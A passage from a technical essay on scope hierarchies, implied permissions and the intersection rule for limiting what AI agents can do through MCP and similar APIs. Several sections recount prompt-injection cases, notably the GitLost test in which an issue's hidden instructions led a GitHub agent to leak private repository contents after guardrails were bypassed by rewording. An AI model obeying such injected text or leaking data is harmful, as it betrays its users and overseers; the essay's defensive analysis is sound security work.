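Defaults like Storyblok's old one also break the rule that adding a scope never shrinks the closure. Under such a default, cl(∅) is the set of all scopes, while the closure of a list with one scope is small, so adding the first scope weakens the token and removing the last one gives it full access. A developer who deletes scopes one at a time to find the smallest set that works would grant the token everything by deleting one too many. Requiring at least one scope prevents this.

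Other systems are stricter about empty scope lists. Forgejo doesn't support tokens without a scope. GitHub lets a token with no scopes read public information. WunderGraph, whose software can run an MCP server in front of a company's API, grants no scopes if the token's scope field is missing.

An empty list may also mean that the program can't read the actual permissions. pkg.go.dev's *scopes* (2026), the documentation for the GitHub MCP server's scope code, notes that GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens don't report their permissions in the header. The code returns an empty list for them, as it does for an older token with no scopes. If the server treated that list as "nothing allowed", it would hide useful tools from people with valid tokens. Filtering tools only for older tokens avoids the ambiguity.

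### What MCP requires of servers

The Model Context Protocol revision of July 28, 2026 requires servers to account for scope hierarchies, and the draft for a later revision keeps this rule. If an operation needs the set of scopes R and the token declares S, the server has to test whether R lies within cl(S) rather than S alone.

Checking scopes by exact name can cause repeated approval requests when the server normalizes scope lists as GitHub does. Suppose a token has `user` and `gist`, and the assistant calls a tool that needs `user:email`. The server doesn't find that name in the token and returns a 403 error that lists the missing scope. As the protocol specifies, the client requests a new token with its earlier scopes plus `user:email`, and the user approves. The authorization server drops `user:email` because `user` includes it, and issues another token with `user` and `gist`, so the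 next call fails in the same way. MCP limits clients to a few such attempts, so the loop would end, but the user would have approved the same request several times and the tool would still not work.

The requirement doesn't oblige a server to have a scope hierarchy, and it has no effect on a server whose scopes are independent. Each server decides which scopes imply others, and the authorization specification defines no format for publishing those relationships. A client that connects to EmDash can learn from the metadata that `content:write` and `menus:manage` exist, but its developer has to read the documentation to learn that the first includes the second.

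### A drop box for files

A rule that write access includes read access seems sensible, because someone who corrects an article has to see it. Software often needs to read before writing too. For example, EmDash's tool for updating an article accepts a revision marker that the reading tool returns, which lets the server detect whether someone else has changed the article since it was read. An assistant without read access would have to overwrite the article without seeing its current text.

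Forgejo's rule that permission to write includes permission to read doesn't work for a drop box, such as a folder where students hand in essays. Each student must be able to add a file but not open anyone else's, and no Forgejo token allows this. DigitalOcean's tokens don't either, because someone who adds a scope other than read for a type of resource must also add the read scope by name. But this requirement at least means that the token's list of scopes shows both permissions.

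Papermark rejects the rule for this very reason. Its `documents.write` doesn't imply `documents.read`, so a customer can give a program that feeds in files a token that can't read them back out. But `documents.write` also allows updating and deleting. A student with that token could not read a classmate's essay but could delete it, given its identifier. The trouble is that "write" has no fixed meaning from one service to the next:

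| Write permission | Does it include reading? | Does it include deleting? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgejo's write scopes | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub's `write:packages` | Yes | No, `delete:packages` is separate |
| Papermark's `documents.write` | No | Yes |
| EmDash's `content:write` | Its reference states no such rule and lists `content:read` separately | Yes |

A real drop box needs only permission to create. None of these four scopes offers that, but EmDash comes close when a scope is combined with a role. A Contributor may create content but must be an Author to edit or delete it. If a Contributor's token has `content:write` without `content:read`, the role blocks editing and the missing scope blocks reading. The implied permissions for menus and taxonomies give the token no further access, because both require an Editor. "Write includes read" is therefore a reasonable rule for changing existing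 things but a poor one for adding new ones, so a service that uses one word for both will have the wrong rule for one of them.

### Approving names, granting closures

Implied scopes save people from approving permissions they would consider obvious. Without them, the GitHub token above would have to list seven scopes instead of three, and EmDash's `admin` would need ten others listed with it. A client that left one out would have to request it later. Model Context Protocol warns against servers that reveal missing scopes one at a time, because each new request interrupts the user. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, and long consent screens may have a similar effect, though that experiment tested prompts for single commands. An implied scope also lets a service improve its permissions without breaking the programs that use it, as with EmDash's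 nightly scripts.

The drawback is that the person approves S but the agent receives cl(S). GitHub displays the requested scopes on its authorization form, and a token's saved list may be even shorter. An auditor who later sees `content:write` on a list of tokens has to look up the rule in force at the time to learn that the scope also covers menus. The current rule may differ, because a service can change what a name implies without changing any token. Comparing old and new lists, as EmDash does when a plugin is updated, won't catch such a change.

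A consent screen could show people the closure. This would take seven lines for the GitHub token, which is tolerable, but for `admin` or `repo` the list would be so long that hardly anyone would read it, and replacing the short list with it would leave people no better informed. The screen could instead omit permissions people already expect, such as `read:org` under `admin:org`, and show only the surprising ones, such as menus under `content:write` or an organization's team memberships under `repo`. Someone would have to judge which permissions are surprising. No screen could list everything covered by DigitalOcean's `api:write`, because the scope will also cover endpoints that haven't been built yet.

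## How an implied scope becomes privilege escalation

An implied scope is harmless when it grants only what everyone involved expected, such as permission to read an article that the agent is allowed to edit. It becomes a security problem when it lets an agent exceed a limit that somebody set. Several people may have set limits, so the same token can stay within one limit and exceed another.

### Three baselines

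An agent's effective permissions (E) are everything it can do after the server has applied all its rules. E can exceed what the user may do herself (U), what she approved for the agent (A), or what the current task needs (T).

| E includes something outside | Name | Example on the editor's site |
|---|---|---|
| U, what the user may do | Escalation past the user | A Contributor may not publish other people's articles, but her assistant can |
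| A, what the user approved | Escalation past the approval | The editor approved changes to articles, but the assistant can also delete menus |
| T, what the task needs | Excess privilege | The assistant has to correct one date, but it can delete every article |

All three names describe what an agent can do, whether or not it ever does it, and all three can apply to one agent. The Contributor's assistant is a realistic example under EmDash's older rules, which check only the token's scopes for content operations. It is not a realistic example under the later rules, which also check her role.

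Excess privilege is not escalation, because nobody set a limit at T. No EmDash scope stops at a single article, so if excess counted as escalation, every assistant on the site would always be escalating, and the term would no longer distinguish cases where a limit failed. Excess still matters, because an attacker who misleads the agent can use every permission it holds.

A is harder to define. It makes more sense to count what the editor could have learned from the consent screen and the documentation on the day she agreed than to count everything the server takes the name she approved, `content:write`, to include. Under the broader reading, no implied scope could ever exceed an approval, however surprising it was. The narrower reading still favors the service, since few people read the documentation.

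U depends on who is directing the agent. Normally that is its user, but in a prompt injection attack it is whoever wrote the injected text, and that person may have far fewer permissions.

### An update adds tools to an old scope

EmDash's older reference lists 33 tools, and the later edition lists 45. At least seven of the new tools accept a token with `content:write`: the six for menus and taxonomy terms, and one that cancels a scheduled publication. Some can do lasting damage. `menu_delete` permanently removes a menu, and `menu_set_items` replaces all of a menu's items in one call. If the editor pasted a personal access token into an AI application before the update, the application can use these tools afterwards without asking her again.

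Her old token already had power over menus through the web API, but the update gave the assistant a way to use that power, so a line hidden in an article could now mislead the assistant into deleting a menu. Before the update, the assistant could have deleted one only if it had another way to call the web API, such as a shell.

Menu changes require at least the Editor role, which the user has, so the assistant does not exceed her permissions. It does exceed her approval, because the older reference described `content:write` as covering content and the creation of taxonomy terms, and did not mention changing menus. The web API had always allowed menu changes under that scope, but the assistant could not make them until the update. The menu tools are also excess privilege for correcting a date.

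Tokens with `admin` can also do more through MCP than before, including changing site-wide settings such as the title and main web address. This is not escalation beyond the approval, because both editions describe `admin` as full access to all operations.

If the editor's client had declared only `content_get`, `content_update` and `content_publish`, the assistant could not have changed the menus, because it could not have called the new tools until she added them. But such a list restricts only one client, and anyone who stole the token could still change menus through the web API. Only a scope limited to articles would prevent that, and EmDash doesn't offer one.

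### A path prefix admits the wrong folder

Filesystem, one of the Model Context Protocol project's reference servers, lets an AI application work with files in directories the user has allowed. Allowing a directory implies permission for everything inside it, which is sensible because it saves the user from listing files one by one. But according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), older versions could give access to files elsewhere if the start of their path matched an allowed directory. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known security flaw.) Elad Beber, of the security company Cymulate, reported the problem.

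Suppose the editor allows the folder `/home/ana/site`. The faulty rule and a correct one differ by a single slash:

```
Faulty:   the path starts with /home/ana/site
Correct:  the path is /home/ana/site, or starts with /home/ana/site/
```

The faulty test accepts `/home/ana/site-contracts/salaries.txt`, which the correct test rejects. Permission for a folder should imply permission only for what lies below it, but the faulty rule adds every neighboring folder whose name begins with that folder's name. This exposed no extra files for people who had no such neighbor. But people often name a copy after the original, as in `site-old` or `site-backup`, and an old copy may hold files that they deliberately removed from the current one.

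Version 2025.7.1 fixes the flaw. Under the older numbering, GitLab lists 0.6.3 as the first safe version, while GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, lists 0.6.4.

A server like this usually runs on the user's machine under her account, so it can open only files she could open. Its access stayed within U but exceeded what she approved. This case is clearer than EmDash's menus because no reading of her approval covers a folder she didn't name. Access to the neighboring folder is also excess privilege for any task that concerns only the site.

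No declaration would have prevented this. The editor had already named the right folder, and a more precise list would have gone through the same faulty comparison. She would have needed a separate limit outside the server, such as an operating-system account that can open only that folder.

Some services match prefixes on purpose. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* describes a setting that lists the repositories an AI workflow may read, and an entry can end in a wildcard. The entry `myorg/api*` matches `myorg/api-docs`, but also `myorg/api-keys` if someone creates that repository later. If the workflow's token can read the new repository, so can the agent. This is excess privilege rather than escalation, because the person who wrote the wildcard approved the rule. A list of exact names would prevent it.

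### One permission obtains others

The Rubin Science Platform, where astronomers work with data from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, has a scope called `admin:token` that lets its holder view, create, modify and delete tokens for any user. Retrieving images requires a different scope, `read:image`. But someone with only `admin:token` can create a new token that has `read:image`, or any other scope, and use it. The platform's documentation therefore describes `admin:token` as effectively full administrative access.

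Every check works correctly here, because the image service refuses the old token and accepts the new one. An auditor could still miss the problem, since a closure follows only rules by which one scope includes another. To catch it, the auditor needs a larger set, which one could call the reach of S:

reach(S) = the smallest set R that contains cl(S), and that also contains cl(T) whenever a permission in R lets its holder obtain a credential with scopes T

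The calculation runs in rounds, like the one for closures, but each round also adds whatever the new credentials allow. If S contains only `read:image`, the reach is that one scope, but if it contains only `admin:token`, the reach is every scope on the platform.

Several automated services on the platform use `admin:token` to create tokens for bot users. If such a service took instructions from an ordinary astronomer, it could do far more than she is allowed to do. That would be escalation past the user but not past the approval, because the documentation states the consequence of granting the scope. A service that only needs tokens for its bots has excess privilege if it also has power over everyone else's tokens. A scope for creating only bot tokens would remove most of that excess, but the platform has none. It does have separate scopes for some other powers, such as `admin:userinfo`,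 which lets an application look up users' quotas without access to anybody's token.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on a cluster of machines, has a similar problem. Unless administrators have added further controls, a program that a user creates, called a workload, can load any of the secrets (stored passwords and keys) in its namespace, a section of the cluster. It can also run under any of the namespace's service accounts, which are identities for programs, and use that account's permissions. So a user who is allowed to create workloads but not to read secrets can start a workload that reads them.

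An agent with the same permission to create workloads can thus obtain secrets that its user's role does not include. This is privilege escalation relative to the role as written, although the user could do the same by hand. If the agent's task is to deploy a program that uses no secrets, this access is also excess privilege. A declaration that limits workload creation to a namespace with no valuable secrets or powerful service accounts would prevent this, but leaving "read secrets" off the agent's list does not.

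The Rubin platform lets users prevent their scripts from creating tokens. Creating a token for oneself requires a separate scope, `user:token`, which every user receives on logging in but can leave out of the tokens she makes for her scripts. If a script had this scope, and the server let new tokens carry scopes that the script's own token lacked, the script could gain access its user hadn't approved. Even if the server didn't allow that, the script might create a token that kept working after the user revoked the original.

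The platform's policy is that developers should add a scope only when two users need different levels of access, and that a user creating a token should ideally choose from no more than ten scopes. `user:token` fits this policy poorly because every user has it. It distinguishes a user's access from her software's access, and an agent's permissions have to make the same distinction.

### A tool server uses a broader credential

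A tool server needs a credential to reach the data, and often nobody chose that credential for the task at hand. For example, GitHub Agentic Workflows runs an AI agent when something happens in a repository, such as someone assigning an issue (a request or bug report posted there). The team that owns the repository writes the agent's instructions in plain language. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes a test of one such workflow by researchers at the security company Noma.

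The agent could read the issue's title and text, read other public and private repositories in the same organization, and comment on the issue. In a public repository, the researchers posted an issue that looked like a routine request from a colleague but contained instructions for the agent. The agent then fetched README files from a public and a private repository and posted their contents in a comment that anyone could read. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them by rewording the request.

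Anyone can open an issue in a public repository. In this workflow, permission to open an issue implied permission to read any private repository the agent could read. No table of scopes lists this implied permission. It arises because the agent treats the issue's text as instructions and the tool server carries them out with its own credential, much as Hardy's compiler used its license on a file name that a user supplied. mcp.directory's *GitLost* identifies the component that leaked the data as an MCP server. Restricting the agent's writes to comments gave no protection because the comments were public.

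According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Noma sells software for controlling agents' access and ran the test on its own repositories. The test therefore shows that the attack can work, but not how many organizations have a workflow this broad. Levi calls the problem a vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights blames a workflow with too many permissions and a weak guardrail.

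GitHub's documentation gives some support to both. By default, the agent's tools can read only the current repository and public ones, so somebody has to add a credential before the agent can read other private repositories. But once that credential is in place, the `allowed-repos` setting, which restricts which repositories the agent may read, defaults to `all` if the team leaves it out.

A workflow can receive a broad credential that its author never mentioned. GitHub's *Token Reference* describes a "magic secret", a token that the tool server uses automatically if the repository has one stored under a particular name. Otherwise, the server looks for a general-purpose token, and if there is none, it uses the built-in token, which works for a single repository. Suppose a team stores a general-purpose token so that one workflow can create issues in a second repository. Agents in the team's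 other workflows can then read whatever that token can read, unless those workflows specify a different credential or a limit. A reviewer who checked only the workflow files would not see this access.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no fix in code, and that GitHub had not added Noma's proposed warning about sharing keys between repositories. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a security vendor's newsletter, says that GitHub did update its documentation after the disclosure, but that Noma believes the design flaw remains.

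Two changes that GitHub made before Noma published may reduce the risk. In March, GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) announced that workflows in public repositories would automatically filter out content below a set level of trust. It is unclear whether this filter was active in Noma's test. Noma also owned the repositories, so the test may not show how the filter would treat a stranger's issue. In June, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that workflows could run on the built-in token, which gives teams one less reason to store a long-lived one. Neither change reduces the permissions of a broad token that a team keeps using.

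The leak is escalation past the user, because the stranger who wrote the issue may not read private repositories. Whether the agent also went past the organization's approval depends on how the workflow got its credential. If the team deliberately gave the workflow access to private repositories, the agent stayed within the approval, and Kiteworks argues that it did only what it was authorized to do. If the workflow picked up a token that the team had stored for another purpose, the agent went past the approval. In both cases, access to private repositories is excess privilege for a workflow that only has to answer public issues.

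Willison, in *github mcp exploited*, describes an earlier attack on GitHub's ordinary MCP server. A user asked an assistant to look at some issues, and the assistant created a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that exposed the names of the user's private repositories. The server had access to them because the user did, so the agent stayed within the user's permissions but exceeded those of the person who wrote the malicious issue. Looking at issues in one repository didn't require that access, so it was excess privilege. Willison had worried that people would combine a server that had private data with others that took in hostile instructions and could send data out, but GitHub's server did all three by itself.

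Setting `allowed-repos` to `current` should have prevented Noma's leak, because the agent's tools could then have read only the public repository. A team can also narrow the credential by using a GitHub App, an integration whose tokens cover only the current repository by default, carry only the permissions the workflow declares, and expire when the run ends. The Rubin platform's Portal, which queries other services for the user, avoids the problem by requiring the user to have the scopes for those services too. Someone without `read:image` can't get images through the Portal.

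Limiting an agent to a list of repositories would not protect a workflow that needs private code to answer public questions. The task requires permission to read private code and to post publicly, and an attacker needs only those two permissions. According to IT Magazine's *GitLost*, Noma's recommendations include limiting what an agent may post publicly, especially in response to issues. For such a workflow, the team could have a person check each comment before the agent posts it.

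## The intersection rule and how to compute it

The Rubin platform's Portal fetches an image only if the user's own scopes allow it, whatever the Portal itself may read. The intersection rule extends this requirement to everyone who has set a limit on an agent:

effective = cl(user) ∩ cl(agent) ∩ cl(token)

The intersection (∩) contains only the permissions that appear in every set. cl(user) is everything the user may do, cl(agent) is everything the agent's own ceiling allows, whoever uses the agent, and cl(token) is everything the token's scopes grant, including what they imply. If the task also has a ceiling, the formula includes cl(task) as a fourth set.

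The rule's name appears in *Delegated access for AI agents* (2026), an article by WorkOS, which sells authorization software. In the article's example, an agent may read tickets, update tickets and read customer data. The person using it may read tickets, delete records, export data and use admin functions. Reading tickets is the only permission on both lists, so it is all the agent can do for that person.

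WorkOS also describes what can go wrong when only one of these limits applies. An infrastructure engineer asks an agent to clean up old resources, and the agent, which has all her permissions, deletes a production database replica. Limiting the agent to her permissions can't prevent this, because she is allowed to delete the replica herself. A payroll agent with its own account can read every salary in the company, so it could tell an employee what a colleague earns, and only the employee's own permissions would rule that out.

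If a system sets no limit for one party, the formula uses the set of all permissions for that party, so only the other limits affect the result. Auth0 describes an internal admin portal where the application has no limit and the user's role alone determines the token's scopes. On EmDash, a program that connects with the user's browser session has no token, so only the user's role limits it.

### Broad roles and narrower tokens

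A role has to cover everything a person does in her job, and it usually changes only when the job does. A token can be much narrower, because she approves it for one client. On EmDash, the role therefore sets the most an assistant can do, and the token grants permissions within that limit. The Editor role gives an outside assistant no permissions until the editor approves a token. Even a token with `admin` doesn't let her assistant change the site's schema, because that takes the Admin role. EmDash's *AI tools* describes the assistant as having the same permissions as its user has in the admin panel, but this is accurate only if the token is broad enough, since an editor's assistant with only `content:read` can't edit anything.

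NVIDIA's *API Scopes* describes the same two checks, one on the token's scopes and one on the user's role in a workspace, and a request has to pass both.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, recommends a similar division for agents that run on it. An AWS policy is a document that lists allowed and denied operations, and a program gets its permissions from the role it runs under. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* puts the broad limits on that role, in a policy called a permissions boundary, which still applies if someone later widens the agent's other policies. The narrower limits go in a session policy, which a program supplies when it requests temporary credentials for one task. AWS suggests that these credentials last 15 to 60 minutes.

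A ceiling grants nothing by itself. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user named Shirley has a boundary that allows everything in the file storage, monitoring and virtual machine services. Her only other policy lets her create user accounts, which belongs to a different service. The two policies allow no action in common, so Shirley can't do anything.

### The Author, the Editor and the menus

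Because some scopes imply others, a system can compute the intersection in two ways. It can expand the token's scopes and then apply the role, or compare the names and then expand whatever is left. The two methods give different results on EmDash.

Suppose an Author and an Editor each have a token with only `content:write`, which also implies `taxonomies:manage` and `menus:manage`. According to EmDash, managing menus or taxonomies takes at least the Editor role. Written as scope names, the Author's role covers `content:write` but neither of the other two, while the Editor's role covers all three. (An Author may edit only her own articles, a restriction that scope names can't express.) With S for the token's declared scopes, the calculation is:

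```
Expand the token, then apply the role
  cl(S)           = {content:write, taxonomies:manage, menus:manage}
  cl(S) ∩ Author  = {content:write}
  cl(S) ∩ Editor  = {content:write, taxonomies:manage, menus:manage}

Intersect the names, then expand
  S ∩ Author      = {content:write}
  cl(S ∩ Author)  = {content:write, taxonomies:manage, menus:manage}
  S ∩ Editor      = {content:write}
  cl(S ∩ Editor)  = {content:write, taxonomies:manage, menus:manage}
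```

Expanding the permission names before intersecting them correctly prevents the Author's assistant from deleting a menu. Intersecting the names first allows the deletion, because `content:write` remains in the intersection (an Author needs it) and includes menu permissions when the server expands it.

The wrong order could easily arise when two programs share the work. Suppose an authorization server removed every scope that the user's role didn't cover before issuing the token, and the tool server therefore checked only the token, expanding the token's scopes as the Model Context Protocol requires. Each program would do something reasonable, but together they would intersect first and expand afterwards. EmDash avoids this by checking the user's role again on every call that has a minimum role.

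A developer who tested only with an Editor's account would not notice the mistake, because both orders let the Editor manage menus, even though she approved only `content:write`. Her role and her token's closure both include menu management, so their intersection does too.

### What the order changes in general

Take two lists, A and B, and one set of implication rules that applies to both. Then

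cl(A ∩ B) ⊆ cl(A) ∩ cl(B)

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. To see why, take any permission q in cl(A ∩ B). Some permission p, which is on both lists, implies q. Since p is in A, q is in cl(A), and since p is in B, q is in cl(B). Under shared rules, then, intersecting names first can lose permissions but can't add any.

The smallest example of a lost permission has A = {write} and B = {read}, with a rule that write implies read. The lists have no permission in common, so intersecting before expanding gives the empty set. Expanding first gives {write, read} ∩ {read} = {read}, which is the sensible answer because both parties allow reading, A by implication.

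If a GitHub App may write to a repository but the user may only read it, GitHub correctly gives the app's token for that user read access. JupyterHub's *Technical Implementation* gives another example. JupyterHub runs programming notebooks for many people on a shared server, and its broad scope `users` includes the narrower `read:users:name`. If a token has `users` and its owner has only `read:users:name`, requests with that token can read users' names. If JupyterHub compared only the scope names, it would find no match and refuse these requests.

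On EmDash, the loss would be larger. An Editor's role covers eight of the eleven scopes in the later edition, but not `admin`. If her token had only `admin`, intersecting the scope names before expanding `admin` would leave her assistant with no scopes, while expanding it first would give the assistant all eight.

Losing permissions is safer than gaining them, but it can lead people to grant too much. AWS lists as a common mistake widening an agent's permissions after an access error without checking whether the agent should have had that access, then never revoking the addition. A faulty intersection would keep causing such access errors.

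The general result doesn't apply to the Author's menus, because the role and the token follow different implication rules. `content:write` implies `menus:manage` for a token but not for a role, so intersecting first added permissions.

A set is closed under a rule if it already contains everything the rule would add. The Author's permissions are not closed under the token's rule, because they include `content:write` without `menus:manage`. For a token with scopes S and a role with permissions R:

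- cl(S) ∩ R never contains anything outside R.
- cl(S ∩ R) can contain permissions outside R, unless R is closed under the token's rule.

The Editor's permissions are closed under that rule, so expanding late can't take her assistant past her role.

In the formula, cl(user) therefore has to be the closure under the role's own rules, which on EmDash means the ladder of roles. Expanding the Author role with the token's table would add menu permissions to it, and the intersection would no longer exclude them.

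The result of the calculation needs the same care, because it looks like any other list of scopes. For the Author, it is {`content:write`}. If a program saved that list in a new token and a server expanded it without checking her role, her assistant could manage menus again.

A server can avoid these problems by never building a combined list. A permission is in an intersection exactly when it is in every one of the sets, so the server can look up what a call requires and test each party separately:

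```
Allow the call only if
  the scope it requires is in cl(token)
  and the user's role permits it
  and the agent's ceiling permits it
  and the task's ceiling permits it, if there is one
```

EmDash's two checks follow the first two lines. The server expands only the token's scopes, and does so before comparing them with anything else.

### Operations and resources

The intersection has to cover resources as well as operations. GitHub applies the rule to both. If an app can access repositories A and B, and the user can access B and C, the user's token can access only B.

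The calculation has to treat each combination of operation and resource as a separate permission, so that "write to A" and "write to B" are different permissions. Suppose the user may write to repository A but only read B, while the app may read and write to both. Intersecting the operations and the resources separately would give read and write as the shared operations, and A and B as the shared repositories. Combining these results would let the app write to B for a user who may only read it.

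An Author in EmDash is a similar case. Her token's scope allows changes to any article, but her role allows changes only to her own, so the intersection is changes to her own articles. A server that compared only permission names would find `content:write` in both the scope and the role and let her assistant edit everyone's articles.

WorkOS's *Your AI agent shouldn't inherit your admin's permissions* (2026) describes the company's own product, which leaves resources out of the intersection. The intersection can establish that an agent may read customer records, but not which customers' records. WorkOS advises developers to check the resource separately at each tool.

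### The rule in deployed systems

Several services apply versions of the rule, but they don't all intersect the same sets. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, uses it for delegated permissions, which let an application act for a signed-in user. The ATH Protocol, which governs how services issue tokens to agents, uses a formula that intersects three sets.

| System | Limit from the user | Limit on the agent or app | Narrower grant |
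|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra, delegated permissions | What she may do at the resource | Scopes granted to the app for her | None beyond those scopes |
| GitHub App user tokens | Her access to repositories | The app's permissions, and the accounts where it is installed | Optionally, one repository |
| AWS roles | None in these policies | The role's own policy and its permissions boundary | Session policy |
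| WorkOS, delegated agents | Her current permissions | The agent's ceiling | None |
| ATH Protocol | What she consented to | What the service's operator approved | What the agent requested |

With Entra's delegated permissions, the service that holds the data checks the two limits separately. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives the example of Alice, who uses an application to open a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. OneDrive checks that `Files.Read` is among the scopes listed in the token, which are the ones the application has for Alice. It also checks its own rules to see whether Alice may open the file, which in this simplified example must be in her own drive. The request fails if either check fails, so the token doesn't have to list everything Alice may read.

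This division can make a scope's name misleading. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes an application with `User.ReadWrite.All`, which allows updates to every profile in an organization. An ordinary employee who runs that application still can't update a colleague's profile. But an application can also hold permissions without a signed-in user, and then there is no second set to intersect. According to Microsoft, `Files.Read.All` used on behalf of a user covers the files that user can already open, while the application permission of the same name covers every file in the organization. Microsoft also refuses to grant some high-risk permissions to any agent identity, which further limits what agents can do.

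GitHub's version of the rule also limits an app to the accounts where it is installed, regardless of the user's access or the app's list of permissions. GitHub explains that an app installed only on someone's personal account can't act in her employer's organization, even if she is a member there. An administrator of the organization can therefore keep an app out by not installing it.

The AWS policies in the table all apply to the role the agent runs under, so they don't limit the agent to what its current user may do. If two employees with different permissions use the same agent, its role, boundary and session policy may be identical for both. In AWS's guidance for agents, the resource checks the user's permissions separately, using the user's token.

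WorkOS comes closest to the basic rule, with one set of permissions for the user and one for the agent. A developer defines the agent in what WorkOS calls a blueprint, which sets a ceiling on the agent's permissions, such as reading customer records and sending email. A vice president of sales may also change those records and manage billing, but her agent gets only the two permissions in the ceiling. If a support representative who may only read customer records starts the same agent, it can only read them. If the agent runs without a user, its ceiling is the only limit.

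The ATH Protocol has no set for what the user may do. Its "user-consented" set records what she agreed to, which matches the approval (A) in the earlier comparison of baselines, not her own permissions (U). In its example, the operator approved an agent to read products, change the shopping cart and place orders, and the agent asked to place orders. The user consented only to reading products and changing the cart, so the token leaves orders out. If she had consented to a permission she doesn't have herself, nothing in the three sets would remove it, so the service would have to check her own permissions when the agent used the token. The protocol is more informative than the others in one respect, because the response that contains the token also lists the approved, consented and effective scopes, which lets a developer see which limit removed a permission.

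These systems also differ in when they do the calculation. JupyterHub repeats it on every request, so when a user loses a role, her tokens immediately lose the matching permissions. WorkOS's June article recommends recalculating on every tool call, but the product WorkOS announced in September recalculates only when the agent renews its token. In the example configuration, a demoted user's agent can keep her old permissions for up to five minutes. Developers can set the token lifetime to as long as an hour.

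### Empty lists

A program that computes an intersection must distinguish the set of all permissions, which represents a party that has set no limit, from the empty set, which means that the parties agree on nothing and the agent may do nothing. Many systems store the set of all permissions as an empty list, because an administrator who sets no limit leaves the field blank, but an empty list is also the natural way to store the empty set.

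Alexandria's *Permission Model*, the documentation of a platform for running AI agents, shows how this can go wrong. It describes an agent's effective tools as the intersection of four lists: those of the agent, the user, the user's group and the server. An empty list means "no tools" for the agent but "no limit" for the other three. The published code combines the lists two at a time and, whenever one is empty, returns the other.

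Suppose an agent's list contains only `calculator` and the user's contains only `web_search`. The group has no ceiling, and the server's ceiling allows four tools:

```
agent and user     [calculator] and [web_search]   gives []
then the group     [] and []                       gives []
then the server    [] and [web_search, calculator,
                           sql_query, database]    gives all four tools
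```

The first step correctly finds that the two lists have nothing in common. In the last step, the code treats the empty list as a missing limit and returns the server's whole ceiling. The agent can now use `sql_query` and `database`, which are on neither the agent's list nor the user's. If the administrator had set no ceiling for the server, the final list would have been empty, and the component that runs the tools would have refused every call. Adding a ceiling to restrict agents would therefore give this agent four tools instead of none.

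None of the documentation's own examples would reveal the fault, because none of them combines two non-empty lists that have nothing in common. The software that Alexandria actually runs may differ from the printed code. If it doesn't, the fix is to store "no limit" as a separate value, here called ALL:

```
intersect(ALL, B) = B
intersect(A, ALL) = A
intersect(A, B)   = whatever is in both A and B
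```

With this change, an empty result stays empty through every later step. The ATH Protocol instead issues no token when the intersection is empty, so no later program has to interpret an empty list.

GitHub has a subtler version of the problem. When an app requests a user token, it can limit the token to a single repository. If the user or the app can't access that repository, GitHub ignores the restriction. A strict intersection would contain no repositories, but the token instead covers every repository that the user and the app share. This never exceeds the user's or the app's permissions, but it can exceed the task's. For example, if someone removes a user from the one repository an assistant should work in, the assistant could end up with access to twenty others. GitHub's response doesn't list the token's permissions either, since its `scope` field is always an empty string for these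 tokens. The app would have to query GitHub separately to find out which repositories the token covers.

A WorkOS blueprint can also list the roles and organizations that may start the agent. If a developer leaves those lists empty, any member of any organization may start it. The permission ceiling still applies, but the agent may have many more users than the developer expected. WorkOS considers this default reasonable during development but rarely right in production.

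### Wildcards, bypasses and overrides

A program can correctly intersect a ceiling that contains a wildcard if it expands the wildcard before comparing. AWS boundaries often contain patterns such as `s3:*`, which covers every operation in the file storage service. If the program compared `s3:*` and `s3:GetObject` as plain text, they wouldn't match, and the agent would lose a permission that both policies allow.

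But a wildcard can also remove one of the limits. In Alexandria, an agent whose list is `["*"]` gets whatever its user may have, because the agent's set no longer excludes anything from the intersection. With that list, the infrastructure engineer's agent could again delete whatever she can.

Alexandria skips the calculation for its highest role, `super_admin`, whose own permissions restrict an agent least. The code checks for that role first and returns the server's ceiling without applying the agent's, so when a super-admin uses an agent limited to `calculator`, the agent gets every tool on the server's list.

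An override can look like an intersection when the new list only removes tools. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes how CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, combines an agent's tools with those of a task. If the task has its own list, that list replaces the agent's. If the task's list is undefined, the agent keeps all its tools. A developer can use a task list to narrow access, for example by giving a financial agent only the market data tool during research and withholding the tool that executes trades. But the rule doesn't require the task's tools to be on the agent's list, so a task could also add a tool. The paper proposes adding roles as a fixed upper limit, which would turn the override into an intersection. An agent with a `DataReader` role couldn't use a writing tool even if the plan assigned it one.

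### AWS grants that bypass a boundary

On AWS, a resource such as a stored password can have a policy that lists who may use it. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, a request within one account generally needs permission from either the caller's policies or the resource's, so AWS takes the union of the two, not the intersection. A permissions boundary doesn't always limit the combined permissions.

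Whether another policy can grant an operation that the boundary excludes depends on how the boundary excludes it. An explicit deny forbids the operation and overrides any permission from elsewhere. An implicit deny means only that the boundary doesn't include the operation among those it allows. AWS illustrates the difference with a user named Nikhil, whose boundary explicitly denies access to a folder of logs and doesn't mention Secrets Manager, the service that stores passwords and keys. If someone adds Nikhil to the log folder's own policy, he still can't write there, but if someone adds him to a stored secret's policy, he can retrieve and decrypt that secret.

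Agents on AWS usually run under a role, and each run is a session of that role. For them, the result depends on whom the resource's policy names, as AWS (2025) sets out:

| Whom the resource's policy names | Can an implicit deny in the boundary block access? |
|---|---|
| A user such as Nikhil | Yes for his other permissions, no for this one |
| The agent's role | Yes |
| One particular session of that role | No |
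| Everyone (`*`), with a condition that picks out the role | No |

For a role session, leaving aside organization-wide policies and the wildcard case in the last row, the calculation is roughly

effective = (((P ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ D) − X

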